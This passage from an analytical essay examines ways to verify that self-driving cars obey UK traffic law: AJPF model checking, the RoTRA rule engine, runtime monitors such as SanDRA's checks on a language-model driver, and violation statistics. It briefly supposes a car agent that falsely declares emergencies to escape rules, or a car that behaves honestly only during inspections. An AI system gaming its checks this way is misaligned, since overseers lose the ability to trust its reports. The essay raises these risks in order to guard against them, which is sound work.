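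Collenette and colleagues would pass the reactive agent in a driving test and fail the morally bankrupt one, but both could easily pass an AJPF check restricted to single-action musts. If the check also covered care and attention, the right turn would be a counterexample. A certificate that an agent "never ignores a must" would therefore mean very little without a list of the musts it covers.

The remaining option is to replace each vague must with specific stand-ins. Collenette and colleagues suggest that obeying the shoulds can partly serve this purpose, and the reactive agent's driving supports that suggestion. A programmer could also write the stand-ins directly. For example, □(A *turn_right* → B *oncoming_clear*) means that the agent turns right only if it believes there is no oncoming traffic in the way. AJPF could check this as easily as the ban on overtaking, given percepts that change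 only at a query, and an agent that turned regardless would fail the check. But a proof about stand-ins doesn't cover the situations nobody thought to list, which careful drivers also deal with.

### Ignoring a "should" for a good reason

Collenette and colleagues propose a companion property: the agent does not ignore a "should" unless it has a good reason. For an action *a*, this could be:

□((A *query* ∧ B *should(a)*) → (B *reason(a)* ∨ (A *query* U (A *other* U A *a*))))

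Either the agent believes it has a reason to skip *a*, or it performs *a* before doing anything optional. In this version, *other* covers the other shoulds as well as the musts.

The logic is no harder than before, but deciding what counts as a good reason is difficult. Collenette and colleagues want agents to be able to weigh social norms, other motorists' behaviour and the urgency of their own goals. Urgency is an awkward choice because the morally bankrupt agent skips the "shoulds" to finish sooner, so it would pass if being in a hurry counted as a good reason.

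Somebody would have to write a fixed list of reasons for each "should". For example, a car should return to the left lane after overtaking, and a good reason not to might be another slow vehicle just ahead in that lane. The agent should also get its reasons from percepts. If its own plans can add *reason(a)* freely, it can ignore any "should" and still satisfy the property.

Musts have exceptions too. Collenette and colleagues write that the Code allows drivers to set aside nearly all of its rules when ethics demands it, which is hard to reconcile with proving that an agent *never* ignores a must. RoTRA handles part of this problem through the context, since most of its rules don't apply in an emergency. But the car itself reports the context, so an agent that declared an emergency at every red light would get a much shorter list of rules and could truthfully claim to have obeyed them all.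 Anyone who proves the must property should therefore also prove that the agent reports an emergency only when it believes there is one.

### From the proof to the road

Collenette and colleagues get from the must property to a law-abiding car in one step, on the condition that RoTRA represents the rules correctly. Written out in full, the argument has more premises:

1. RoTRA's rules match the mandatory rules of the Highway Code.
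2. RoTRA works out the correct list from its rules and the reported situation.
3. The agent's beliefs about the road are true, and cover everything the rules mention.
4. The agent reports its context, beliefs and intentions fully and honestly, in the vocabulary that RoTRA uses, and does so often enough.
5. RoTRA's list reaches the agent unaltered and becomes part of its beliefs.
6. The agent never ignores a must that it believes is in force. **AJPF proves this premise.**
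7. The vehicle runs the program that AJPF checked, AJPF and the agent's interpreter work correctly, and the environment model allowed for every list that RoTRA can return.
8. The vehicle carries out each command correctly, before the situation has changed.

From these it follows that the vehicle obeys the mandatory rules, at least those that the formulas cover.

The fog-light example happens to show how the conclusion can fail while the AJPF result stays true. As printed, the car reports *visibility_clear*, but r226b tests for *visibilityClear*. Prolog treats these as two unrelated words, so r226b would not apply. Perhaps another rule supplied the directive, such as the one for Rule 236, or perhaps the query contains a misprint. If the mismatch were real and no other rule supplied the directive, RoTRA would return three directives instead of four, with no error message, and the agent would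 obey all three but leave its fog lights on.

Some of the other premises could be verified. RoTRA is a short program, and Collenette and colleagues say they are well placed to verify it formally. AJPF can help show that the agent reports honestly, by proving that it keeps querying and doesn't invent emergencies. But checking the agent's program can't show that the agent's beliefs are true or that the brakes work.

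Honesty also depends partly on the manufacturer. Collenette and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests. A manufacturer could submit one agent for verification and install another, or have the car report accurately to RoTRA only during inspections. Collenette and colleagues accept that RoTRA only moves the problem of trust from the car to RoTRA and the people who certify it.

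## The case for checking the car's motion or its record instead

AJPF proves one of the eight premises in that argument. Two rival approaches check directly whether the car obeys the rules, without examining the agent's program. One states each rule in terms of positions, speeds and times, and checks the car's planned movements against it as the car drives. The other treats occasional violations as inevitable and measures how often they happen.

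The case for checking the car's motion is that traffic law mostly governs what vehicles do. Someone standing at a stop line can see whether a car stopped without knowing its program's beliefs. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) argue that compliance "can be fully controlled" unless other road users break the rules. They object that many vehicles have traffic rules buried in various parts of their software. They want the rules in one explicit place, as in RoTRA, with formal methods to ensure that the car follows them.

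UK law supports this approach. Under section 44 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a self-driving vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, with a person in control. Anyone applying this test must assume that nothing can be proved about that hypothetical person's state of mind. An agent's belief that the light was green therefore can't excuse a car that runs a red light. The same assumption presumably means that an offence requiring proof of intention wouldn't count as an infraction.

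### Safe following distance

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires drivers to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop. German law has a similar rule. Neither gives a distance in metres, so a program can't check either rule until somebody specifies the distance.

Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps its speed for its reaction time and then brakes as hard as it can. It stops behind the other car if the gap at the start is larger than

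```
d = v·t + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)
```

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *t* its reaction time and *b* its strongest braking, while *w* and *B* are the speed and strongest braking of the car in front. The first term is the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the second is the distance it covers while braking, and the third is the distance the front car covers before it stops. Loos and colleagues used a similar condition for cruise control, but theirs also allows for the rear car accelerating during its reaction time.

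Suppose a car travels at 16.7 metres per second (37 mph) behind one travelling at 11.1 (25 mph). Both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the reaction time is one second. The rear car covers 16.7 metres before braking and 17.4 while braking, and the front car covers 7.7. The gap must therefore exceed 26.4 metres. In temporal logic the rule is □(*vehicle_ahead* → *gap* > *d*), where *d* is the required gap. The formula contains no beliefs or goals.

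The formula can give too small a gap when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car travels at 20 and brakes at 4, and ignore reaction time. The rear car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the front car needs 50, so the formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 metres. But with a gap of 10 metres, the cars collide after about 1.4 seconds, while both are still braking, even though the rear car would have stopped short of the front car's final position. In this case the gap has to exceed (*v* − *w*)²/(2(*b* − *B*)), which is 12.5 metres.

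### A checker with a machine-checked proof

Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, worked through these cases in 2016 using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They assumed an instant reaction and divided the problem by where the rear car would stop:

- If it stops before the front car's starting position, there is no collision.
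- If it stops at or beyond the front car's final position, there must be a collision.
- If it stops in between, the result depends on the speeds and brakes, as in the last example.

They proved that their checker reports a safe distance exactly when the cars would not collide if both braked fully. Isabelle then generated a working program from the definitions they had proved correct. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) later published the proof under the same title in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle proofs.

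The team ran the checker on recordings of human drivers on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. It processed 3.9 million readings in under three minutes and found a safe distance in 99.74% of them. This figure overstates how often the drivers kept a safe distance, since it assumes they react instantly.

The checker also treated the readings as exact. When Rizaldi and colleagues allowed for measurement errors, the share of cases in which it could confirm a safe distance fell to 99.05% with an uncertainty of 1/128 and to 90.92% with an uncertainty of 1/8. The driving was the same, but the checker couldn't decide the remaining cases, so a cautious vehicle would have to treat them as unsafe.

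In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, added reaction time and formalised three German rules on overtaking:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Do not endanger following traffic when moving left | □(*begin_overtaking* → *safe_distance_behind*) |
| Return to the right lane as soon as possible | □(*merging* ↔ *safe_to_return*) |
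| Do not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken | □(*finish_overtaking* → *safe_distance_behind*) |

The sign ↔ means "exactly when". The team tested a path produced by an existing controller for autonomous vehicles. The path broke the second rule because the car returned only when it was safe, but not as soon as it was safe. The path passed after the team weakened ↔ to →, which removes "as soon as possible" from the rule.

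The same example shows how much the result depends on the choice of rules. At the start, the overtaking car travels at 16.7 metres per second and is at most 19 metres behind a car travelling at 11.1. At these speeds, the worked example above requires a gap of 26.4 metres, so the overtaking car is too close. None of the three formulas detects this because they all concern vehicles behind the overtaking car.

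### Checking where the car could go

Rizaldi and colleagues checked a finished path, but reachability analysis can reject a driving decision before the car has a path for it. The computer calculates every position and speed the car could reach in the next fraction of a second, given the limits of its engine, brakes and steering. It removes those that could overlap with another vehicle or that break a rule, then repeats the calculation from the rest. If none remain at some point, the car can't carry out the decision safely and lawfully.

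*SanDRA* applies this to decisions made by a large language model. A program describes the traffic to the model in words, and the model returns three suggestions, ranked from best to worst. Each combines a speed action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right). The system translates each suggestion into temporal logic and adds three German traffic rules, which require the car to keep a safe distance, not brake abruptly without reason, and not exceed the speed limit. It then tests the suggestions in order and uses the first that passes. If none passes, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop.

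In one example, the car approached traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster". The model's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. The reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds, because every position the car could reach overlapped with the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. The second choice also failed. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, avoided a collision but couldn't satisfy all the rules, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The system therefore used the fail-safe plan.

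The developers also tested the system on a simulated motorway, in runs of about six seconds. They compared it with DiLu, another driver based on a language model, which had no formal check. They tried two ways of predicting the other cars: assuming constant speed, and allowing for every movement within set limits. These are the results for dense traffic on four lanes, from 30 runs of each version:

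| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps obeying all three rules, out of 30 | Distance travelled | Steps using the fail-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | None available |
| Constant speed, rules not checked | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| Constant speed, rules checked | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| All movements, rules not checked | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
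| All movements, rules checked | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

Checking the rules clearly helped, but even the last version broke at least one of them in about nine steps out of 30. This was mainly because most runs began with the car already too close to the one in front, so it had to brake to get back to a legal distance. A checker can only prevent new violations. The improvement also had drawbacks, because the car made an emergency manoeuvre in about a quarter of its steps and covered less ground.

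The reachable sets are deliberately slightly too large, because exact ones are generally infeasible to compute. An empty set therefore proves that no acceptable path exists, but a non-empty set might not contain one. The "provably safe" guarantee depends on the fail-safe plan, which the system computes in parallel, and on other vehicles staying within the limits assumed for them.

A path rejected for breaking a rule can sometimes be repaired, which saves the time needed to plan a new one. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for determining whether repair is possible, and tests it in simulators and in the real world. *SanDRA* mentions repair as one way to reduce emergency manoeuvres.

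### What a runtime monitor can catch

A runtime monitor checks rules while the vehicle operates. Its great advantage over AJPF is that it needs no access to the decision program. *SanDRA* could not have used AJPF on its language model, which has no plans or guards to examine. It checked the model's suggestions instead, which took only 0.033 seconds on average.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe driving, treats each vehicle as a black box and imposes a contract on it, as *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains. Each rule pairs a condition, such as a minimum gap, with a response that avoids collisions if it starts while the condition holds. A monitor checks the condition, and a simple backup controller takes over when the condition fails. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) points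 out that outsiders can check compliance with such a rule. A regulator could therefore apply one monitor to cars from several manufacturers without asking for their source code.

However, a monitor detects a breach only when one is planned or already under way. Before anyone sold the car, AJPF could find the fault in the headlights plan described earlier. A monitor would find it on the first foggy night when the car stopped at a red light, and only if somebody had given it the rule on headlights. On journeys without those conditions, it would report nothing wrong even though the fault was there.

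A monitor also can't check far ahead. In the motorway test, *SanDRA* checked 1.6 seconds ahead when it allowed for all movements of the other cars. A car at the test's top speed of 30 metres per second needs five seconds to stop, even at the strongest braking the test allowed. The fail-safe plan has to cover the remaining time. Without such a plan, the monitor might detect a red light only when the car could no longer stop for it.

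### An acceptably low risk of infractions

The case for measuring violations is that "never" is the wrong standard for a machine with imperfect sensors. Anyone who promises that a car will never break a rule must either exclude sensor faults, as those who verify decisions do, or make a promise the car can't keep. Human drivers don't meet this standard either. *SanDRA* left out the traffic rules when it tested its suggestions on recorded urban traffic, because so many of the human drivers had broken them.

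Sometimes a good driver should break a rule. The section "Traffic Laws – Constraint or Cost?" in *Autonomes Fahren*, a German book on automated driving, considers it reasonable to value human life above the traffic code. Treating a law as a cost instead of an absolute constraint lets the car break it for something more important. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a compromise called a rulebook, which ranks the rules so that a car may break a minor one to obey a major one, such as by crossing a lane marking to avoid an obstacle. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) similarly suggests ranking clearance to pedestrians above staying in lane.

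The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also allows some risk of breaking traffic rules. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a human monitoring it. Under section 1, it travels legally if it does so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act gives no figure for this risk, and the government must assess it for the places and circumstances in which the vehicle will drive.

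The Act is stricter once the vehicle is on the road. Section 8 lets the government suspend, change or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction, without the company's agreement. The government doesn't have to, and presumably wouldn't for every parking violation. But a manufacturer can't assume a low infraction rate will protect it from the consequences of one serious breach.

Part 1 of the Act, which contains these provisions, was still not in force in June 2026. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until a Statement of Safety Principles takes effect, which needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on 17 June and, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, laid it before both Houses. The deadline for responses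 was 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

The first of the ten principles in *Automated vehicles* is that a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and follow the Highway Code. This includes the Code's advice, so the "morally bankrupt" agent, which obeys only the mandatory rules, would not satisfy the principle. The overall standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. The draft describes this standard as behaviour that examiners can test. It sets no numerical target because there are too few self-driving vehicles in Great Britain to produce statistically meaningful results in the short to medium term.

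A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same standard. According to *Automated vehicles*, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must show that it is free from unreasonable risk. They must also submit a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. A proof from AJPF could be part of that evidence but would not be enough alone. If countries adopt the regulation, it should come into force in early 2027.

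### How many miles without a violation?

Suppose a regulator accepts one violation per million miles. Driving a million miles without a violation isn't enough to show that a car meets this standard. A car whose true rate was exactly one per million miles would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a violation.

More generally, if violations happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *r*, this chance must be at most 5%. The distance required is therefore

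*n* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

A single violation during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/*r*:

| Highest acceptable rate | Miles needed with no violations | Miles needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 per million miles | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 474 million |

A test fleet of 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about four years to cover 3 million miles. If the manufacturer changed the software in that time, then strictly speaking it would have to start again or argue that the change made no difference.

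Miles are also a poor unit for many rules. A car can drive thousands of miles on motorways without meeting a stop sign. For Rule 171 it's better to count stop signs. By the same calculation, about 3,000 correct stops in a row would support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. The stops need to be varied, because 3,000 stops at the same quiet junction would be little evidence of how the car behaves at others.

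The measured violation rate is only as accurate as the monitor that counts the violations. To detect every failure to stop at a stop sign, the monitor needs an accurate record of the car's position and speed, and a definition of stopping. It also shouldn't count repeated readings of one violation as independent violations. The Highway 101 recordings have ten readings a second, so one driver who follows too closely for ten seconds produces 100 unsafe readings.

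### Why crash rates don't answer the question

Published safety figures for driverless cars often measure crashes rather than traffic violations. *Automated vehicles* cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. Waymo found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than with human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence about safety and, unlike any AJPF proof, it covers the sensors, decisions and controls together.

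The crash rate doesn't show how often cars break traffic rules, because most violations hurt nobody. A car can run a stop sign on an empty road every day without crashing. A car that obeys every rule can still be in a crash if somebody drives into it from behind. The crash rate could therefore fall while the rate of violations rose, or the other way round.

The comparison also uses a different standard from the UK's, which is a careful and competent driver. In *Automated vehicles*, the government treats Waymo's figures as evidence that current driverless cars perform better than an average human driver, but notes that the figures come from one company. It stresses that a careful and competent driver is better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

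If Waymo's fleet had driven its 56.7 million miles without a violation, that would be evidence of a rate of at most one violation per 19 million miles. The crash figures don't show whether it did, but a fleet this large could produce useful evidence on violations if the company recorded and published them.

### Replies from the decision side

Someone who verifies decisions could object that checking motion is also vulnerable to false beliefs. A monitor usually gets the positions of other road users from the car's own sensors. If the camera misses a pedestrian, a path straight through the pedestrian looks legal. The monitor's formulas refer to positions rather than beliefs, but the positions it checks in practice are estimates.

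A monitor also can't make a poor driving agent drive well. In the *SanDRA* tests, when the checker had to intervene often, the car obeyed more rules but kept making emergency manoeuvres. In the traffic lights example, by the time the system checked its options, the car was going too fast for any of them to be fully legal. The mistake was an earlier decision about speed, the kind of decision a proof about the agent could cover in advance.

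These replies have some merit, but checking the car's motion can catch errors that a proof about its decisions misses. For example, AJPF could not detect that a term was missing from the distance condition in the cruise-control study. Without that term, the condition allowed a gap of about 34 metres. The safe-distance formula above requires about 49 metres for the same speeds, brakes and reaction time, so a monitor using it would have reported the gap as too short.

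Measuring how often a car breaks the rules doesn't reveal why it does so. Two cars might have the same record of running a red light every million miles, one because of dirt on its camera and the other because a programmer told it to do so when it was late. The first needs better sensors, while a model checker could find the fault in the second before it left the factory. The cause also matters legally. Section 17 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government issue notices demanding information, and one of the purposes listed in section 16 is to investigate "whether, how or why" a vehicle committed an infraction. If the driving agent has explicit beliefs and plans, they can help investigators work out why it broke the rule.

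Measuring also detects a violation only after it happens, on a road or in a simulation. A fault like the one in the headlights plan may not appear in millions of miles of sunny driving. After a software change, researchers can repeat a proof in hours or days, but rebuilding the fleet's record may take years.

Still, a proof about decisions can't show that a vehicle meets the standard of an "acceptably low risk", because faulty sensing or control can also cause violations, and someone has to measure those. It is probably best to combine all three methods by proving what the agent will decide, monitoring what the car is about to do, and counting the violations it commits.

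### Three questions that divide the approaches

The weight each method deserves depends partly on whether the rules are written down correctly. All three methods need written rules, but at different levels of detail. A proof about decisions can use a directive such as *stop* without defining it. A monitor needs an exact line and speed, and anyone counting violations needs a definition that settles borderline cases. More detail makes a rule easier to check but creates more chances to get the law wrong.

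The methods also differ in how they handle mismatches between the agent's beliefs and actions and what happens on the road. A decision proof assumes there are none. A monitor can compare the car's planned or actual movement with the rules, though it still relies on sensors. A record of violations includes the effects of any mismatch, provided that whoever keeps it can reliably see what happened.

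Monitors and records work with any kind of driver, including a neural network or a language model. But a proof about decisions needs a program whose decisions are written in a form that a model checker such as AJPF can examine. It is unclear whether today's driverless cars contain such a program. If a car does not, the manufacturer would have to redesign it before anyone could prove that it never ignores a mandatory rule.

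## Are the rules written down correctly?

Unless the encoded rules match the law, AJPF's proof doesn't show that a car obeys the law. AJPF can't check whether they match, because it compares a program with a formula, and traffic rules are written in English. A person has to judge whether the formula means the same thing as the rule. If it doesn't, even a correct proof is about a different rule.

Rules 170 to 172 make a good test because Alves and colleagues published every stage of their work on them: the English text, the LTL and the agent's plans. They don't discuss the literal readings of their formulas given here, and they didn't write the repaired versions.

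### Three rules in temporal logic

For Rule 172, the duty to give way when emerging across broken white lines, Alves and colleagues print this formula, here with shorter names:

□((*on_road* ∧ *enter*) ∧ ((*broken_line* ∨ *give_way_sign*) → *give_way*))

The mistake is the "and" between the two halves. "Always" applies to both, so the car has to be on the road and entering the junction at every moment of the run. A parked car breaks this formula, and so does a car that waits at the line for a bus to pass. Entering belongs in the "if" part:

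□((*on_road* ∧ *enter* ∧ (*broken_line* ∨ *give_way_sign*)) → *give_way*)

The repaired formula is closer to the rule, but it works only if *give_way* can be true while the car enters. Alves and colleagues treat entering and giving way as two actions, and AJPF's action operator covers only the agent's last action. Since *enter* and *give_way* can't both be the last action, in AJPF the formula would ban the car from ever entering.

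Giving way isn't really an action at all. The Vienna treaty, *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), defines it as not continuing or resuming a manoeuvre that might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. On this definition, the duty limits when the car may enter:

□((*enter* ∧ *broken_line*) → ¬*forces_others*)

Here *forces_others* means that entering might make someone on the main road brake or swerve abruptly. The formula no longer includes the sign because the MUST in Rule 172 depends on the broken lines. If the main road is empty, the car can enter.

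The formula for Rule 171, on stop signs, is:

*stop_sign* → □(*stop* U (*gap* ∧ (*gap* U *enter*)))

The rule is meant to require that the car stops until there is a safe gap, and that the gap lasts until the car enters. But "*p* until *q*" doesn't require *p* if *q* is already true. On an empty road there is a gap from the start, so a car that rolls over the line without stopping satisfies the "until", even though it commits the offence that Rule 171 describes.

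In other respects the formula is too strict. "Always" applies the "until" at every moment, including after the car has crossed, so the car has to enter the junction again and again for ever. It also applies during the approach. If there is no gap, a car 100 metres away should already be stopping. A better version uses "release", like the property suggested earlier for AJPF:

□(*arrive* → (*stopped_at_line* R ¬*enter*))

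Once the car reaches a junction with a stop sign and a solid line (*arrive*), it may not enter until it has stopped. The advice to wait for a safe gap needs a separate formula.

Rule 170 has two formulas, one for entering and one for giving way:

□((*watch* ∧ ¬*crossing* ∧ *gap*) → ((*gap* ∧ ¬*crossing*) U *enter*))

□((*watch* ∧ *crossing*) → *give_way*)

The rule advises drivers to watch out for other road users, but *watch* appears only in the "if" parts of the two formulas, so a car that never looks satisfies both. Neither forbids entering without a gap. The first also requires that, once the car has looked and found the junction clear, nobody steps out until it has entered. If somebody does and the car waits for them, the formula is false. A closer translation of the advice is □(*enter* → (*watched* ∧ *gap* ∧ ¬*crossing*)), where *watched* means that the car has looked since it arrived.

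The same team encoded Rule 170 differently in 2020. That version ends with ◇*enter*, which Alves and colleagues explain as the car "may enter" at some time, but ◇*enter* means that the car does enter at some time. LTL has no operator for permission, so anyone encoding the Highway Code in it has to turn each "may" into something else or leave it out.

AJPF verified twelve other properties and never checked these formulas. Given the printed formula for Rule 172, it would have reported a violation in the first state, where the car is still away from the junction. Formulas that are too strict tend to be noticed this way. The formulas for Rule 170 are more dangerous because a careless agent satisfies them, so nobody has a reason to recheck them.

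### From formula to plan

In 2020 Alves and colleagues also set out a procedure for turning a formula into plans. Each action in the formula becomes a plan, and whatever the agent learns from one action becomes a guard for the next. For Rule 170 the result is:

```
enter-junction : (empty)    <- watch
enter-junction : JC         <- cross
enter-junction : JC, RU     <- exists
enter-junction : JC, RU, SG <- enter
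```

JC is the belief that the car is at the junction, RU concerns road users, and SG is a safe gap. In the formula, *cross* is a pedestrian's action. In the second plan it is the car's action, and read literally, that plan has the car drive across the junction before checking for a gap. RU also changes meaning, from "there is a road user" at first to "there is no road user" in the last two plans.

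The team corrected both mistakes when they wrote the Gwendolen program, changing *cross* to *check_cross* and RU to *no_road_user*. They describe their changes as details for clear syntax. But the corrections came from programmers who knew how junctions work, not from the procedure, so applying the procedure automatically would have kept the mistakes.

### Vague words and missing deadlines

In the same study, one symbol for "safe gap" covers gaps in traffic and every situation at a junction that calls for extra care, including crossing a box junction and waiting in a lane to turn. This keeps the language small, but it also merges duties that a driver would treat differently.

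*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) defines a safe gap as free space at least as long as the car. It leaves the actual size to later refinement because the size depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. Without that refinement, the definition would accept gaps that are too short to cross at a busy junction. If traffic on the main road moves at 30 mph, a gap of 4.5 metres, about one car length, passes in a third of a second. A car that takes four seconds to cross needs about 54 metres.

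The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* gives some numbers. Rule 126 recommends a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, at least double that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice. Rule 163 suggests leaving at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. Someone encoding the rules can use these figures, but they are advice, and "up to ten times" still requires choosing a specific gap for ice.

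There is no existing number that defines "considerate". Rule 144 prohibits driving "without reasonable consideration for other road users", and it warns that people may drive dangerously without meaning to, so a formula about what the agent believes can't capture the whole offence. Whoever encodes the rule can keep the vague word and let another program decide when it applies, as with the percept *safe_gap*. The formula then stays faithful to the rule, but the decision is made in code that a lawyer is unlikely to read. Replacing the word with a threshold at least puts the decision in the formula, where people can argue about it.

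Many deadlines are missing too. Rule 114 requires drivers to switch off their fog lights "when visibility improves", without giving a number of seconds. Rule 171 requires a stop but doesn't specify how long. Alves and Schwammberger call the time limits in their model *t*₁ and *t*₂ without assigning them values. Leaving the values out is more honest than inventing them, but a monitor can't run without them. The drafters were precise where they wanted to be. Under Rule 113, night begins half an hour after sunset and ends half an hour before sunrise.

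### Exceptions and emergencies

Rule 174, on box junctions, has an exception and then an exception to the exception. A driver MUST NOT enter the yellow box until the exit is clear. A driver turning right may nevertheless enter and wait, if only oncoming traffic or other vehicles turning right are in the way. At signalled roundabouts this permission disappears, and the driver must be able to cross the box without stopping. If *exit_clear* also covers that last condition, the rule becomes:

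□(*enter_box* → (*exit_clear* ∨ (*turning_right* ∧ *only_vehicles_in_way* ∧ ¬*signalled_roundabout*)))

If the person encoding the rules forgets the first exception, the car will obey the law but may wait a very long time to turn right, whereas forgetting the second makes the car break the law.

The formula doesn't settle what happens when a pedestrian is waiting to cross the side road. Rule 170 advises the driver to give way, but the exception in Rule 174 mentions only vehicles. A driver worried about getting a ticket raised this in the comments on *Changes to the Highway Code* (2022), by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests. The DVSA replied that drivers should obey signals and markings, and that individual circumstances determine whether it is safe to give way. A programmer can't encode that answer, though a person can work with it.

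Emergencies are harder because the rules that mention them don't define them. Rule 145 bans driving on the pavement except to gain lawful access to property or in an emergency, and Rule 130 lets drivers cross certain painted areas in an emergency. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025) adds two exceptions to its code for Rule 171. One exempts emergency vehicles, and the other exempts any vehicle that has a "justification". The code doesn't restrict what counts as a justification, and the paper's examples include time constraints, so a car that is running late wouldn't have to stop.

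Sartor and Wyner intend a second program, acting as a police officer or judge, to decide afterwards whether the reason was good enough, but they describe this part as work in progress. Another piece of their code lets a vehicle break a must whenever it has enough penalty points left to cover the penalty. Each penalty also makes the vehicle less willing to take risks. For example, a vehicle that loses 3 of its 12 points becomes a quarter less willing. An agent that works this way may be a fair model of some human drivers, but it could not pass a check that it never ignores a must.

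### Police officers, lights and signs

Under Rule 105, drivers MUST obey signals from police officers. Under Rule 109 they MUST obey traffic lights and signs that give orders, including temporary ones. Neither rule covers what to do when an officer waves a driver through a red light. Human drivers know the answer, so the omission rarely matters to them.

The *Convention on Road Traffic* sets an order of precedence. Article 6 puts instructions from officials directing traffic above lights, signs, markings and the general rules. Article 5 puts traffic lights above priority signs, and signs, lights and markings above the other regulations. Someone encoding the rules could copy this order directly.

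These articles don't rank temporary signs against permanent ones, and nor does Rule 109. Often this does no harm. If a temporary sign at roadworks shows 30 and a permanent one shows 50, a car doing 30 obeys both. But if a temporary sign requires a left turn and a permanent one bans it, a driver can't obey both. Most drivers would follow the temporary sign, because it was put up for circumstances that the permanent one doesn't cover. The encoder has to write this priority into the rules explicitly.

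### Two musts that contradict each other

Suppose the light is red and an officer waves the car on. A program that encodes both rules without ranking them returns *must(cross)* and *must(not_cross)* on the same list. Two formulas of the kind used earlier for RoTRA's directives then apply:

□((A *query* ∧ B *must(cross)*) → (A *query* U (A *other* U A *cross*)))

□(A *cross* → ¬B *must(not_cross)*)

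The first formula requires the agent to cross before it does anything optional or asks for a new list. The second forbids it to cross while it believes *must(not_cross)*. The list changes only at a query, so if the agent crosses in time, it still holds that belief and breaks the second formula. If it doesn't cross in time, it breaks the first. No agent can satisfy both formulas, however well programmed. AJPF would report a counterexample, and the programmer could spend days searching the agent for a fault that is in the rules.

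Removing the contradictory list from the environment model makes the proof succeed, but the proof then no longer covers a car that meets an officer at a red light.

It's better to settle the conflict before the list reaches the agent. Defeasible logic does this with rules that hold unless a stronger rule defeats them:

- Rule *a*: if the light is red, the car must not cross.
- Rule *b*: if an officer waves the car on, the car must cross.
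- Rule *b* is stronger than rule *a*.

At an ordinary red light only *a* applies. When the officer is there too, *b* defeats *a*, and the list contains *must(cross)* alone. In Prolog the same idea takes two lines, in which `\+` means "it can't be shown that":

```
must(cross)     :- officer_waves_on.
must(not_cross) :- red, \+ officer_waves_on.
```

If the camera misses the officer, the car stays at the red light, which is usually the safer mistake. Sartor and Wyner handle exceptions similarly, by adding the condition that no exception applies. They also point to research on Queensland's overtaking rules that uses defeasible deontic logic, a version of defeasible logic designed for duties and permissions.

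RoTRA's simple matching can't express this directly, because an extra belief never removes a directive from its list. An encoder could add the belief *no_officer* to the conditions of the red-light rule. But the car would have to report *no_officer* at every red light, and if it failed to, the duty to stop would be dropped without warning. RoTRA's "emergency" context can switch off a whole group of rules, but that is too many when an officer overrides one light.

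A program could help find the conflicts by testing each of the 48,828 pairs of RoTRA's 313 rules to see whether both rules can apply at once and require incompatible actions. Somebody would first have to list which actions are incompatible. Alves and Schwammberger plan a more thorough check that would run models of several rules side by side in UPPAAL, but they report no results from it.

Their example of a conflict is a green arrow that permits a turn while the main light is red. Rule 176 of the Highway Code bans crossing the stop line on red, and Rule 177 permits driving in the direction of a green filter arrow. A search for contradictory obligations would miss this conflict, because a car that stays put breaks neither rule, even though it blocks the filter lane.

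Alves and Schwammberger argue that no single ranking of the rules can work everywhere, because priorities depend on the situation. This seems right for a choice such as whether to cross a solid line to avoid a child, but too pessimistic for conflicts between officers, lights and signs, which the treaty has ranked since 1968.

### When the rules change

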